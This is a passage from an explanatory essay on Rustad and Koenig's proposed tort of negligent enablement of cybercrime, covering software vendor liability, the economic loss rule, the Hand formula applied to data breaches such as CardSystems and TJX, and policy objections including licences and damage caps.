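# Rustad and Koenig's Tort of Negligent Enablement, from Insecure Software to AI Models

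## What gap in the law was the negligent enablement tort meant to fill?

Negligent enablement of cybercrime is a proposed tort in American law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for damages. Under the proposal, a software company that carelessly releases an insecure product would have to compensate people harmed by criminals who exploit it. This would be a new branch of negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

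Michael Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, and Thomas Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University, proposed the tort in "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime", published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2005. They aimed it at software vendors, the companies that sell or license programs, and at vulnerabilities, the flaws in a program that an attacker can use to break its security. Two years later, they applied the same thinking to companies that hold personal data in *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches*. Even in 2005, a victim's chances of winning a lawsuit against a vendor differed from the chances against a data holder.

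A theft that year shows the difficulty an injured person faced. Intruders broke into CardSystems Solutions, a card payment processor, and exposed up to 40 million MasterCard accounts. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, repeats a claim that they got in through vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Windows 2000 and its web server software, though much of the blame also fell on CardSystems, which had failed to adopt security measures it had agreed to. Victims of identity theft spent an average of $1,400 and 600 hours over two to four years clearing their names, according to a Texas legislative analysis cited in Johnson (2005), *Cybersecurity, Identity Theft, and the Limits of Tort Liability*. If a thief had used one cardholder's details to run up debts in her name, she would have needed to find someone she could sue for such losses.

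### The thief and the licence

In principle, a victim of data theft could already sue the thief, under several existing torts and under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But hackers are hard to identify, many operate from countries where American courts cannot reach them, and those the police catch tend to be judgment-proof, meaning they have no money to pay damages. A victim's lawyer therefore looks for a defendant who can be found and can pay.

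Johnson thought the best candidate was the company that had held the data. Plaintiffs agreed, and filed a class action against CardSystems in a California court in June 2005, days after the press reported the breach. The law on such claims was unsettled, but California had a statute that required businesses to protect personal information with reasonable security and let injured customers sue for damages. Rustad and Koenig overlooked or discounted this statute when they wrote in 2007 that no statute gave consumers such a right. But it applied only to businesses that owned or licensed personal information, so it did not cover a company that had merely written the software.

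A buyer seeking compensation from a software vendor would look first to the contract. Software comes with a licence, and most American courts treated the transaction as a sale of goods under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that the states have adopted at least in part. Article 2 allows a seller to disclaim its warranties, limit the remedy to repair or replacement, cap damages at the price paid, and exclude liability for knock-on losses such as lost business. Vendors did all four. Courts could strike out a term as unconscionable, which roughly means too unfair to enforce, but they seldom did so between businesses. In one case that Scott describes, an office supply company blamed defective software for its bankruptcy and sued for more than $2 million, but a federal appeals court held in 1991 that the disclaimers in the contract prevented it from recovering anything.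 Ordinary buyers could not negotiate better terms either. The New Republic's *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software* describes their choice as "take it or leave it".

At least one user had challenged the licence in court. In 2003 Marcy Hamilton, a film editor in Los Angeles, sued Microsoft after thieves stole her social security number and bank information online, according to CRN's *Microsoft Should Be Liable For Shoddy Security, Suit Says*. An intellectual property lawyer told the magazine that the law appeared to favour Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft found the suit interesting because it challenged Microsoft's power to protect itself through licensing terms (*Security, Patents Occupy Legal Front*, 2003).

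The cardholder in the CardSystems theft did not even have a licence to challenge, because any terms that came with the software on those servers were between the vendor and CardSystems. Contract law therefore gave her little or nothing to enforce against the vendor. It also weakened the position of CardSystems, the one party that might have passed her loss back to the vendor.

### What negligence required of her

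A negligence claim needs no contract, but the plaintiff has to prove five elements, which Scott sets out for software. The vendor must have owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her or people in her position. It must have breached that duty. The breach must have been a cause in fact of her injury, which in most cases means that the injury would not have happened without it. The breach must also have been a proximate cause, meaning that the injury was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the vendor responsible. Finally, she must have suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates.

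The first question is duty, because a careless vendor is not liable in negligence unless it owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Judges decide whether a duty exists, largely on policy grounds, and in 2005 they had not settled the point for insecure software. The few precedents were mixed. In 1979 a federal court in New Jersey declined to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice". In 1984 a federal court in Ohio allowed a negligence claim to proceed against a computer seller that had allegedly recommended programs it should have known were inadequate. It reasoned that people in the computer industry must meet the ordinary standard of their trade, as electricians and plumbers must. Both plaintiffs were customers, and most courts held that a buyer with a contract had to sue on the contract rather than in negligence. This rule barred a licensee's negligence claim, and the vendor had no recognised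 duty to a cardholder, who had no contract with it.

Her losses made this worse because, on the usual view, they were all financial: hours on the telephone to banks, fees and a ruined credit record. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, states the general position that everyone must take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others, but that there is no general duty to avoid accidentally causing them economic loss. Under the resulting economic loss rule, a plaintiff who has suffered no injury or property damage usually cannot recover financial loss in negligence. If the same flaw had opened the valves of a chemical plant and burned her, the rule would not have barred her claim.

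The US Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship*, a 1986 case about defective ship turbines, by dividing losses between tort and contract. Tort law covers unexpected injury to people and to property other than the product itself, while disappointing products are left to contract law because the buyer and seller can agree on who bears the risk and adjust the price to match. That explanation depends on a bargain, and the cardholder never made one with the vendor. Musser gives an explanation in Lawfare that fits strangers better, which is that financial harm spreads easily from one person to the next, and without the rule a defendant might face claims from people it had never dealt with or heard of.

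The rule was hard to apply to data, since a deleted file is somewhat like a broken object. In 1994, after a faulty IBM disk drive destroyed a trucking company's records, a federal appeals court held that the data was in effect part of the computer system, so its loss counted as damage to the product itself and not to "other property". Scott argued that insecure software is different because the customer, not the vendor, creates the data, and an intruder, not the product, destroys it. That argument might help a business whose files a hacker had wiped, but it would be much less useful to someone whose card number a thief had copied and used. The cardholder's prospects also depended partly on where she sued, because not all state courts applied the rule strictly. The California Supreme Court, for example, had allowed recovery of foreseeable financial loss in a 1979 case.

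The thief's crime could also defeat a claim if it counted as a superseding cause. This is a later act, such as an unforeseeable crime, that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Scott reports that, under the traditional rule, a third party's crime generally had this effect unless it was "highly foreseeable". Courts sometimes reached the same result by finding no duty, because people may ordinarily assume that others will not commit deliberate crimes. In 1996, a federal court in Oklahoma relied on that ground to dismiss claims against a manufacturer of fertiliser and blasting caps over the bombing of a federal building.

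A federal appeals court gave two reasons for this attitude in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a suit against video game companies over killings by a young player. First, the threat of punishment deters most people from most crimes, so a defendant need not normally plan for them. Second, the criminal law is designed to concentrate blame on the offender and any accomplices, and making a bystander pay would suggest that the offender was not entirely responsible. Techdirt's *Microsoft Finally Sued Over Security Vulnerabilities* (2003) reports that Microsoft first responded to the Hamilton suit with this defence, blaming hackers for any criminal activity.

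Scott quotes Rustad and Koenig's argument on foreseeability, that in a networked world one should expect criminals to find and exploit known vulnerabilities in operating systems. The evidence supported them, as a public centre at Carnegie Mellon University was compiling weekly bulletins that each listed hundreds of software vulnerabilities. A company that sees its own product listed every few weeks has more warning of criminal misuse than a fertiliser maker that has never dealt with a bomber. Still, Scott doubted that general awareness of hackers was enough, since a court might ask whether the particular plaintiff's injury was highly foreseeable, not merely whether someone would be injured.

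### Why the authors called it cost-shifting

Rustad and Koenig saw these rules as a single arrangement that let vendors pass the cost of insecure code on to the people who used it. Making software secure is expensive before release because it means slower development, more testing and perhaps fewer features, while insecure software leads to expensive intrusions and clean-up later. The vendor decides how much to spend before release, and if licences and tort doctrine spare it the later costs, it has a financial reason to spend too little.

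Scott's account of the industry explains why customers often did not leave such a vendor for another, as they would in an ordinary market. Vendors competed to release early and repaired flaws later with patches, some of which introduced new flaws. They generally shipped programs only in machine-readable form, so buyers could not inspect the code, and changing suppliers was costly even for a buyer who had learned of serious failings. The law could also be stricter with buyers than with vendors. On Scott's reading, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, required corporate executives to certify that their computer systems were secure, but the vendors of the software on those systems did not have to certify anything.

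The software industry blamed ingenious criminals and negligent customers. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Bad Code*, Rustad and Koenig complained that vendors did this instead of admitting to "the obvious risks created by their own lack of adequate testing". CardSystems shows that the vendors had a point about customers. But a vendor could be careless even when its customer was too, and cardholders had no control over either company.

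Rustad and Koenig's diagnosis still has support. In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) attribute poor software quality largely to the fact that consumers, not developers, bear most of the harm. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Risky Business' *The EU Throws a Hand Grenade on Software Liability*, the US government likewise criticised software makers for using their market position to disclaim liability by contract. One can accept all this and still think that the old tort rules have good reasons behind them, or that regulation would work better than lawsuits. Rustad and Koenig wanted vendors to bear part of the cost of a crime whenever reasonable precautions would have prevented it.

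### Answering for somebody else's wrong

American law had long held people liable, in scattered cases, for harm that someone else deliberately caused. The clearest example is negligent entrustment, which applies when a person gives a dangerous thing to someone he knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. An adult who hands a loaded gun to a small child, for instance, is partly responsible in law if the child shoots someone. His liability rests on his own carelessness in handing over the gun, so a court doesn't have to treat him as the shooter.

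Courts kept the doctrine narrow. According to the *Meow Media* passage that Scott relies on, most of the cases involved young children with things like firearms or blasting caps. When the wrongdoer was older, courts held defendants liable only if they had equipped a particular person whose bad intentions were clear at the time. Landlords are a different sort of exception because, as Musser notes, their special duty to protect tenants from foreseeable crime comes from their relationship with the victim and does not depend on whether they armed the offender.

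In 1999 Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, named the wider family of torts in an article called "Enabling Torts", which traced the idea through to the lawsuits then under way against handgun makers. Goldberg and Zipursky's *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009) describes a varied set of cases involving drivers who leave the keys in cars that thieves then take, hosts whose drunken guests drive home, and gun manufacturers whose marketing arguably makes it easier for criminals to get weapons. In each, one person's carelessness gives another the opportunity to do wrong.

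The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, built on Rabin's idea in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts consult but do not have to follow. Goldberg and Zipursky objected strongly, warning judges that the Restatement misstated the law on this subject. So "enabling" was a useful label for a set of actual court decisions, but experts disagreed about whether those decisions added up to a general principle.

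Software also differs from the central entrustment cases. A vendor sells to a business like CardSystems, not to the thief who later exploits the vendor's mistakes. The business is neither a child nor, as Scott points out, a buyer with criminal plans. The vendor is more like the driver who leaves the keys in the car than the adult who gives away the gun. This weakens the precedent, because entrustment cases depend on what the defendant knew about one recipient, whereas a software vendor can only know that hackers in general exist.

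Careless enabling also differs from aiding and abetting, which is deliberate participation. In criminal law, according to Just Security, an aider and abettor must intentionally do something to further the crime, with the purpose that it succeed. Civil courts generally require somewhat less, only that the defendant knew of the other person's wrong and gave it substantial assistance. Carelessness satisfies neither test. A driver who leaves his keys in the car enables a theft, but he aids it only if he left them there by arrangement with the thief.

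The abstract of Rustad and Koenig's 2005 article proposes a tort of negligence, but it also speaks of vendors who aid and abet cybercriminals. Taken literally, that phrase would have defeated the proposal, because aiding and abetting requires knowledge of the wrongdoing, and a vendor can know for months about a security hole in its program without knowing of any break-in. The cardholder could never have proved that Microsoft knowingly helped the people who broke into CardSystems. Under a negligence theory, she could instead argue that a careful company would have expected intruders like them.

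## What would a victim have to prove under the proposed tort?

Rustad and Koenig's tort keeps the five elements of an ordinary negligence claim: duty, breach, injury, cause in fact and proximate cause. In 2005, they mainly wanted to change the duty. They asked courts to recognise a "modified duty of care" under which software companies would have to build reasonable security into their products and services. It would cover flaws that criminals can exploit, but not programs that merely crash or lose a day's work. Musser criticises this focus on security in reform proposals generally. A victim who could rely on this duty would still have to prove the other four elements, some of which are hard to prove after a computer break-in.

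### Where the duty comes from

Rustad and Koenig built the duty out of sales warranties, premises liability and negligence-based product liability.

The standard of quality comes from warranty law. Under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the contract disclaims the promise. The 2005 abstract similarly refers to "safe software suitable for its environment of use". A web server has to work on the open internet, where attackers constantly look for weaknesses, so it is unsuitable if it can be compromised by a familiar attack, even if it runs perfectly in a laboratory. Unlike a warranty, a duty in tort would not arise from the licence, although vendors would presumably try to disclaim it too.

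Premises liability makes owners or occupiers liable for unsafe property, including some foreseeable crimes committed there. A business can therefore have a duty to guard against criminals with whom it has no connection. Rustad and Koenig, in their 2007 article on data holders, cite decisions from Delaware and North Carolina that held businesses liable for attacks on customers, partly because earlier crimes at the same place had made another more foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a vendor has fair warning once intruders have repeatedly exploited its product. But a mall owner controls the car park and can post guards there, while a vendor can do little after handing over its program except send out patches. The comparison therefore fits a company that runs its own servers better than it fits the vendor of the software on them.

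Product liability can protect people who never bought anything from the defendant. In 1916 New York's highest court allowed a driver to sue Buick over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Other states came to accept that manufacturers can owe a duty of care to people with whom they have no contract. Car cases also offer a precedent for requiring companies to design against other people's bad conduct. According to The New Republic, courts were at first reluctant to hold car makers responsible for crash injuries, but over some thirty years they came to require reasonable care to protect passengers in a collision. Car makers don't cause the collisions, but they know that collisions happen. Jane Chong, who wrote the magazine's series, warned against relying too heavily on this analogy. Car defects usually threaten people's physical safety, while "software" covers everything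 from video games to aircraft navigation.

All three models leave open why the vendor should pay rather than, say, the business that installed the program. Rustad and Koenig argued in 2005 that the vendor is the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from law and economics for whoever can prevent a loss at the least expense. Vendors know the most about vulnerabilities in their own products and can correct the code once for every customer.

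The argument has merit, but Rustad and Koenig also applied it to other defendants. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005), they wrote that internet providers were generally in the best position to limit online fraud and defamation, and proposed requiring them to remove or block an ongoing wrong once they had actual notice of it. In 2007 they said much the same of companies that hold personal data. The claims are compatible if each company is the cheapest avoider for a different precaution, with the vendor responsible for testing code and the data holder for encrypting card numbers. In a theft like the one at CardSystems, though, a court could find two or more cheapest avoiders and would have to decide whose missing precaution mattered.

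The 2005 article is also inconsistent about whom the duty protects. It proposes that vendors be liable to "consumers and other third parties", yet it describes the first element as a duty that the vendor owes "to its customer". A cardholder whose details sat on a CardSystems server could sue only under the wider phrase. That phrase fits the proposal better, because the abstract lists the theft of personal data among the injuries that need a remedy, and most victims of such a theft are, like the cardholder, strangers to the vendor. On that reading strangers can sue, but a court adopting the tort would have to reword the first element to allow it.

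### Breach, and what the vendor must have known

The abstract mentions criminals who exploit "known vulnerabilities" without specifying who must know of them. If the vendor had to know, it could avoid liability by not looking for flaws. Writing alone in 2006 about the theft of trade secrets, Rustad limited liability to vendors that "knew or should have known" of the vulnerability, in a passage that he and Koenig repeated in 2007. This is the usual standard in negligence, and it fits the 2005 article's remark that vendors have better information about "known or developing" flaws. It is stricter than the actual-notice standard Rustad and Koenig set for internet providers. A vendor is in breach if it ships a flaw that competent testing would have caught, even if it didn't know about the flaw, but not if no reasonable testing would have found it.

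Software has too many bugs for every one to count as negligence. A Carnegie Mellon University estimate of 20 to 30 bugs per thousand lines of commercial code, cited in The New Republic, would mean at least 800,000 in the 40 million lines of Windows XP. Most bugs are harmless to security. A plaintiff would do best with a familiar, avoidable mistake. Chong's example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, allowing an attacker to overwrite what lies next to it. Programmers have long known how to prevent this, yet it was still among the most common serious vulnerabilities in 2013. A flaw in a program's overall design would be harder to prove careless, since automated tools are less likely to find it.

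For data holders, Rustad and Koenig proposed a more exact test in 2007, the Hand formula. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case in which the barge *Anna C* sank after a towing company's employee had secured mooring lines badly. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

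B < P × L.

In a data case, P, the probability of harm, depends on the chance that someone takes the data and the chance that criminals then misuse it. Misuse is more likely when an organised group breaks into a company's website for card numbers than when a burglar steals a laptop, probably for the laptop itself. The same data therefore needs more protection on the website.

Rustad and Koenig quote figures that allow a rough calculation of whether a company was negligent in not encrypting customer data. Gartner, a technology research company, estimated that a business could encrypt the data for as little as $6 per account, against a cost of at least $90 per account if the data was compromised. Encryption rarely removes the whole risk, but it is worth buying if it lowers the probability of a costly exposure by more than 6/90, or about 6.7 percentage points, over the period the $6 covers.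 If encryption cuts the risk from 10% to 3%, it saves an expected $6.30 per account, and a company that goes without it is negligent. If the risk was only 5% to begin with, even perfect encryption saves just $4.50, and the company may reasonably do without it.

The answer depends heavily on the estimated loss. The same article reports a Forrester Research estimate of $90 to $305 per record and a Ponemon Institute survey that put direct costs at $54, plus $30 for lost productivity and $98 for lost customers and brand damage.

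| Estimate of the loss | Loss per account | Reduction in risk that justifies spending $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon, direct costs only | $54 | 11.1 points |
| Gartner | $90 or more | 6.7 points or less |
| Ponemon, all costs | $182 | 3.3 points |
| Forrester, upper end | $305 | 2.0 points |

These are mostly costs to the company that lost the data, such as lawyers, call centres and letters to customers. The Hand formula should also count what customers lose. If one exposed account in a hundred leads to an identity theft that costs the victim $1,400, the average from the Texas analysis, that adds $14 per account to Gartner's $90 and lowers the threshold to about 5.8 points. A company already has a financial reason to avoid the $90, but it would ignore the $14 unless somebody could sue for it.

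Rustad and Koenig did not expect courts to make such calculations routinely. They warned that precise data for the formula rarely exists and, following a 1987 appeals court opinion, said it had more "analytical than operational significance". Hand himself had put no numbers into it. They also conceded that many measures, such as staff training, constant monitoring and security audits of every company that handles the data, cost far more than encryption.

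When the defendant is a vendor, the burden (B) is a development cost that it pays once and can spread over every copy it sells. Ponemon's respondents put the average direct cost of a breach at $4.7 million. On that figure, a $2 million security review of a widely used program would be worth its cost if it prevented, on average, 0.43 breaches among all the vendor's customers. That is a low threshold for a popular product. But the plaintiff has to count as B the cost of the testing that would have found the flaw before release, including any delay to the launch. Once a break-in has revealed the flaw, the repair may look like an hour's work on a few lines of code, but the vendor did not know beforehand which lines to fix. The probability of harm (P) is also hard to estimate, because it depends partly on how well thousands of customers install patches and configure firewalls.

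Under Rustad and Koenig's proposal, a vendor would not necessarily escape liability by showing that it tested its code as thoroughly as its competitors did. They cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision in which Hand found it negligent to put to sea without a radio receiver, even though most of the industry did so, because a whole trade may take less care than prudence requires. They explicitly apply this reasoning to software vendors. They also cite a 2007 survey in which executives regarded encrypting laptops, servers, emails and backup tapes as the accepted standard, but only 18% of respondents required it on laptops most of the time.

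### Injury and causation in the TJX breach

Rustad and Koenig applied the tort's elements to a data holder, TJX, which owned the T.J. Maxx discount stores. In December 2006 TJX discovered that intruders had been breaking into its systems on and off since July 2005. They had compromised about 45.6 million card numbers, and banks and individual customers sued. Rustad and Koenig thought the plaintiffs would have "little difficulty" proving a duty, by analogy with shops that fail to protect customers from foreseeable attacks. That was optimistic, since the abstract of the same article lists the fact that courts had not created a duty to secure data among the barriers to recovery. They expected breach to depend on whether TJX had regularly carried out reasonable security audits.

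In practice, such claims were failing because plaintiffs could not prove injury. In a 2006 case, a thief had stolen a laptop on which an employee of Brazos, a student loan company, kept unencrypted customer data. Brazos notified about 550,000 customers, and one of them sued. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed his claim because he could not show that anybody had looked at his information. In Arizona, burglars took hard drives containing customers' records from a health care company, and the court held that a greater risk of identity fraud over the next seven years was not an injury. At CardSystems, the intruders transferred data from only 200,000 of the 40 million accounts. Under these precedents, nearly all the cardholders would have lost, even if the vendor had been very careless.

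Rustad and Koenig wanted courts to treat the exposure of data as an injury in itself. They compared its victims to people who have come into contact with a toxic substance and need regular medical tests even though they are not yet ill. Some of those people can recover the cost of testing, but courts were divided on those claims too. At a minimum, Rustad and Koenig argued, a victim should recover what she has already spent on monitoring her credit reports and taking other steps to prevent fraud.

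These costs are still purely financial, so the economic loss rule is an obstacle. Rustad and Koenig reply that the rule is meant to make people rely on their contracts, which makes no sense for victims who have no contract or whose contract gives them no remedy. They cite a 1985 New Jersey Supreme Court decision that let an airline recover for business it lost when a railway's negligence caused a chemical fire that closed the airline's terminal. Few courts had followed it. The court also relied on the airline belonging to an easily identifiable group. A railway can see which businesses are next to its tracks, but a software vendor can't list everyone whose data its customers will store. Rustad and Koenig acknowledge that the rule also guards against liability out of proportion to fault, but they offer much less of an answer to that concern.

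The rule did not bar a claim over a death. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that an internet investigation service could be liable to a young woman's estate after it sold information that enabled a stalker to find and kill her.

Cause in fact would be harder to prove against a vendor than against TJX. The cardholder would have to show that reasonable testing would have found the flaw, that the intruders used it, and that they would not have got in some other way. The class action against CardSystems alleged that the company had failed to configure its firewalls properly or to encrypt its data. Those allegations helped the case against CardSystems, but would also have let Microsoft argue that the thieves would have succeeded whatever Microsoft did. The cardholder would then have to trace the fraud on her account to this theft and not another. In May 2007 alone, 37 organisations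 reported losing personal data, and TJX could not tell whether one intruder or several had broken in.

Proximate cause depends on how precisely the vendor must have foreseen the crime. Rustad and Koenig expected TJX's lawyers to argue for a "specific harm" rule from premises liability cases, under which a hotel is liable for a shooting only if the same kind of crime has happened there before. They preferred the approach of the Tennessee Supreme Court, which weighs the foreseeability and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The broader approach suits software better, because hackers scan the whole internet for weak machines and may not know whose computer they have found until they are inside. If careless coding is negligent because a break-in is likely, it would be odd for the break-in to excuse the vendor. A court that accepted the new duty would therefore have already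 settled most of the proximate cause question, at least for ordinary data theft.

### Defences and policy objections

The Tennessee court also weighs whether the plaintiff took reasonable care for her own safety. A business that ignored a patch for months could expect to lose part of its damages, and *Carroll Towing* itself concerned a victim's carelessness. This defence is nearly useless against the cardholder, who had no say in how CardSystems ran its servers. The vendor would do better to blame CardSystems and ask the court to divide the damages.

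A vendor would also rely on its licence. In 2007 Rustad and Koenig urged courts to refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce terms that excuse a data holder from liability for careless security. They contrasted data holders with skydiving companies, whose customers choose a dangerous hobby and accept the risk, whereas consumers cannot choose or negotiate how a company protects their data. The argument applies easily to someone who clicks through the licence for an operating system, but less easily to a large company with its own lawyers. The 2005 proposal needs some such limit on disclaimers, because otherwise vendors could defeat their own customers' claims by adding a clause to the licence.

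Rustad and Koenig use enforcement figures to answer the objection that crime is a matter for the police. Congress made economic espionage a federal crime in 1996. By August 2005, prosecutors had brought fewer than fifty cases under the law, none of them against an outside hacker who had stolen trade secrets through known software defects. State attorneys general could sue companies over data breaches, but not to win compensation for individual consumers. These figures are good evidence that the criminal law was not deterring hackers, but weaker evidence that lawsuits would make software safer. Rustad and Koenig support that second claim mainly with the general theory that companies take more care when carelessness costs them money.

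Another objection is that judges should not invent duties. Rustad and Koenig answer that judges had recently done so. Until about three decades before the paper, courts generally denied recovery to people attacked by criminals on business premises. Courts then changed the rule for reasons of fairness and because the owner could prevent the crime most cheaply.

That history also suggests who should create the new tort. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* describes Rustad and Koenig as proposing a statute, but in 2005 they wrote that "courts should recognize" the duty. Their 2007 article on data holders appeals to both courts and legislatures. None of the five elements requires a statute, so a state court could adopt the tort in the first suitable case. A legislature, however, could decide outright whether a stranger may sue and whether she may recover purely financial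 loss, while a court would have to work around decades of precedent.

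## Why has software law not adopted the proposal, and how strong are the objections?

No American court or legislature appears to have recognised negligent enablement of cybercrime by name. Scott drew on Rustad and Koenig's article in 2008 but reported no decision adopting the tort. The New Republic still described it as a proposal in 2013, and Musser, reviewing the law in November 2025, found that software developers faced essentially no liability for financial harm. These reviews rely mainly on published decisions and federal proposals, so they could have missed an obscure trial court ruling.

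Courts allow claims against software makers when faulty code injures someone. Musser cites an Alabama case about a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection and a Washington case about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart, and neither plaintiff needed a new tort. The objections matter most in cases like data theft, where a criminal exploits a software flaw and the victims usually lose only money.

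### Criminals and financial losses

Vendors can object that the hacker caused the harm. Chong argues in The New Republic that courts pay too much attention to the hacker. In 2012, a federal court in California rejected a claim of unfair business practices over a breach of Sony's network, partly because Sony had not profited from the breach. Chong responds that companies do profit from the cheap, hasty development that makes break-ins possible.

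Some product cases favour the vendor. Courts have dismissed claims against the makers of hollow-point bullets used in a mass shooting and of Tylenol capsules that somebody had poisoned. The bullets are a poor comparison because they did what their maker intended, whereas a web server that lets in intruders does not. The Tylenol case is closer, because the package had a tamper-resistant seal and the court held that the product was not unreasonably dangerous merely because a determined criminal could defeat the seal. By that reasoning, a vendor should not be liable for a brilliant attack but could still be liable for a hole that any competent tester would have found.

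A crime also does not always break the chain of causation. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia hearing litigation over a data breach at the bank Capital One considered how foreseeable the hacker's conduct was before deciding whether it was a superseding cause. Scott adds that a court may ask only whether the flaw was a "substantial factor" in the break-in. A plaintiff would probably pass that test even if the customer's own lapses had contributed. The hacker's role therefore makes a case harder to prove, but it does not justify ruling out every case in advance.

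The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle. Scott expected it to keep barring most claims over stolen data, even though he thought tort law was moving towards liability for some security flaws. But in 2014 a federal court in Minnesota, hearing claims over a data breach at the retailer Target, examined the rule in eleven states and concluded that in six it did not bar the claims on its face.

Most writers who discuss financial losses would let victims recover them, according to *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (Hamin, Brackett and Herr, 2024), a review for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Hamin, Brackett and Herr classified 123 articles and other works published between 1967 and 2023, but they warn that their sample may not represent the whole field.

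Abolishing the rule outright, however, could expose developers to open-ended claims. In 2021 a severe vulnerability was discovered in Log4j, a free component that as many as 93% of cloud servers used at the time. Musser reports that one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. If financial loss counted like any other damage, every organisation that spent staff time on such a flaw might try to claim the cost from the developer, even if no hacker had attacked the organisation. That danger justifies some limit on who can recover, or for what, but not denying recovery to everyone.

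### Licences and unpatched computers

Vendors also argue that their customers agreed to bear the risk. This is most convincing when the customer could bargain, as General Electric did when it obtained a clause that made a software vendor accountable for the quality of its product. Scott notes that courts have struck out a disclaimer as unconscionable where the seller had much more bargaining power, used a standard form, supplied complex equipment that the buyer could not assess, and expressly said that the equipment was adequate. But a software buyer may struggle to show that the seller said this, because software vendors carefully avoid promising that their programs will perform particular tasks.

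People who use free software have an even weaker claim in contract, because they paid the company nothing. Chong answers that many of them give the company personal data, which it makes money from. She suggests that a statute could let them sue if a breach of that data harms them. But the licence is no defence against a claim by someone like the CardSystems cardholder, who never agreed to it.

Customers can also leave themselves exposed by failing to install patches. In a 2012 Skype-commissioned survey of some 350,000 people, 40% of adults said they did not update their software when prompted. Chong estimates that about 90% of successful attacks hit unpatched systems. In 2005, Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued on economic grounds for leaving responsibility with users. He warned that too much liability for internet service providers would weaken users' efforts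 to protect themselves and hold back the market for security services. Chong sees the same reasoning behind opposition to vendor liability.

She replies that users don't suffer all the harm their carelessness causes. Criminals often use an infected computer to attack other people, and its owner may never notice. Even prompt patching has risks. Scott cites a 1998 estimate that 7% of repairs were faulty. A business that fails to patch may recover less in damages, but its failure doesn't change how carefully the vendor made the software.

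Writers have not settled how to divide the blame between vendors and users. Hamin and colleagues found that 40 of the 123 works they examined mentioned requirements for users, such as timely patching, but only nine endorsed them and two criticised them. Another idea is "patch liability", under which the vendor pays customers' costs of installing its patches, which would give it a reason to ship fewer flaws.

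### How secure is reasonably secure?

Courts have been reluctant to say how secure a program should be. In 2011 a federal court in Texas rejected banks' claims over a breach at a payment company on the ground that nobody could reasonably rely on a guarantee of absolute security. Chong points out that car makers once won with a similar argument. In *Evans v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to make an accident-proof car. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court rejected that framing, because a company can design a car to reduce injuries without making it crash-proof. A software plaintiff should likewise have to show only that the vendor failed to take reasonable precautions.

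Those precautions are harder to specify. Chong would judge the vendor by how it developed and tested the program, not by the number of known flaws, which may just reflect the program's popularity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, already publishes a framework that covers steps such as modelling risks, auditing code and responding to reported vulnerabilities. Hamin and colleagues found that 34 of their 123 works endorsed using some kind of secure development standard. But they also caution that a short checklist is easy to audit but can miss a serious design flaw, while a broad principle such as "secure by design" covers more but leaves a company less sure of what it must do.

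Commentators also disagree about which type of liability should apply. A negligence claim examines the vendor's conduct, while a product liability claim examines the product. Of the 86 works that discussed both, only seven endorsed both, and neither approach has come to dominate. The choice matters, Scott shows, because a company is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care, but for a design defect the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Vendors would argue that writing code is part of design, and customers that it is part of manufacturing. Rustad and Koenig doubted that courts would extend product liability to software, which fits their choice of negligence.

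Under either approach, a court would easily decide a case about an administrator password that nobody could change. Less obvious mistakes might take years of litigation to resolve, and vendors would face uncertainty in the meantime.

### Ruinous damages

The size of the possible damages is a more serious worry. A flaw exists in every copy of a program, so one mistake can harm millions of people at once, and insurance against losses that occur together is hard to buy. The security writer Roger Grimes warned that every vendor, even a one-person shop, would be liable for unintentional mistakes. Chong calls this a straw man. Lawmakers could, for instance, impose stricter duties on software for power plants than on video games, and let vendors defend themselves by showing that they followed good practice. They could also exempt open-source software, which volunteers often write and give away.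 None of the works in the Atlantic Council review argued for making open-source developers liable.

Capping damages is another option, but a cap is difficult to design. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan a national cyber strategy, proposed making vendors liable if they failed to patch a known vulnerability within ninety days, with damages capped at 15% of the vendor's annual revenue. Musser points out that this cap seems to apply to each lawsuit. SolarWinds, whose software hackers compromised in 2020, counted 425 of the 500 largest American companies among its customers. If each had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed 425 × 15%, or almost 64 times its annual revenue.

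Caps also face an economic objection. If a vendor cannot charge enough to cover the harm its product causes, the product may do more harm than good, and a cap would keep it on the market. A possible answer, which Musser notes, is that losses from cyberattacks are unusually hard to predict and tend to strike many customers at once.

Liability's effect on innovation is uncertain. Musser cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found in 2017 that caps on damages reduced incentives to patent new medical devices. If liability slowed innovation, caps should have increased those incentives. Medicine is very different from software, but the finding is a reason not to assume that liability always slows invention.

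### Musser's alternative

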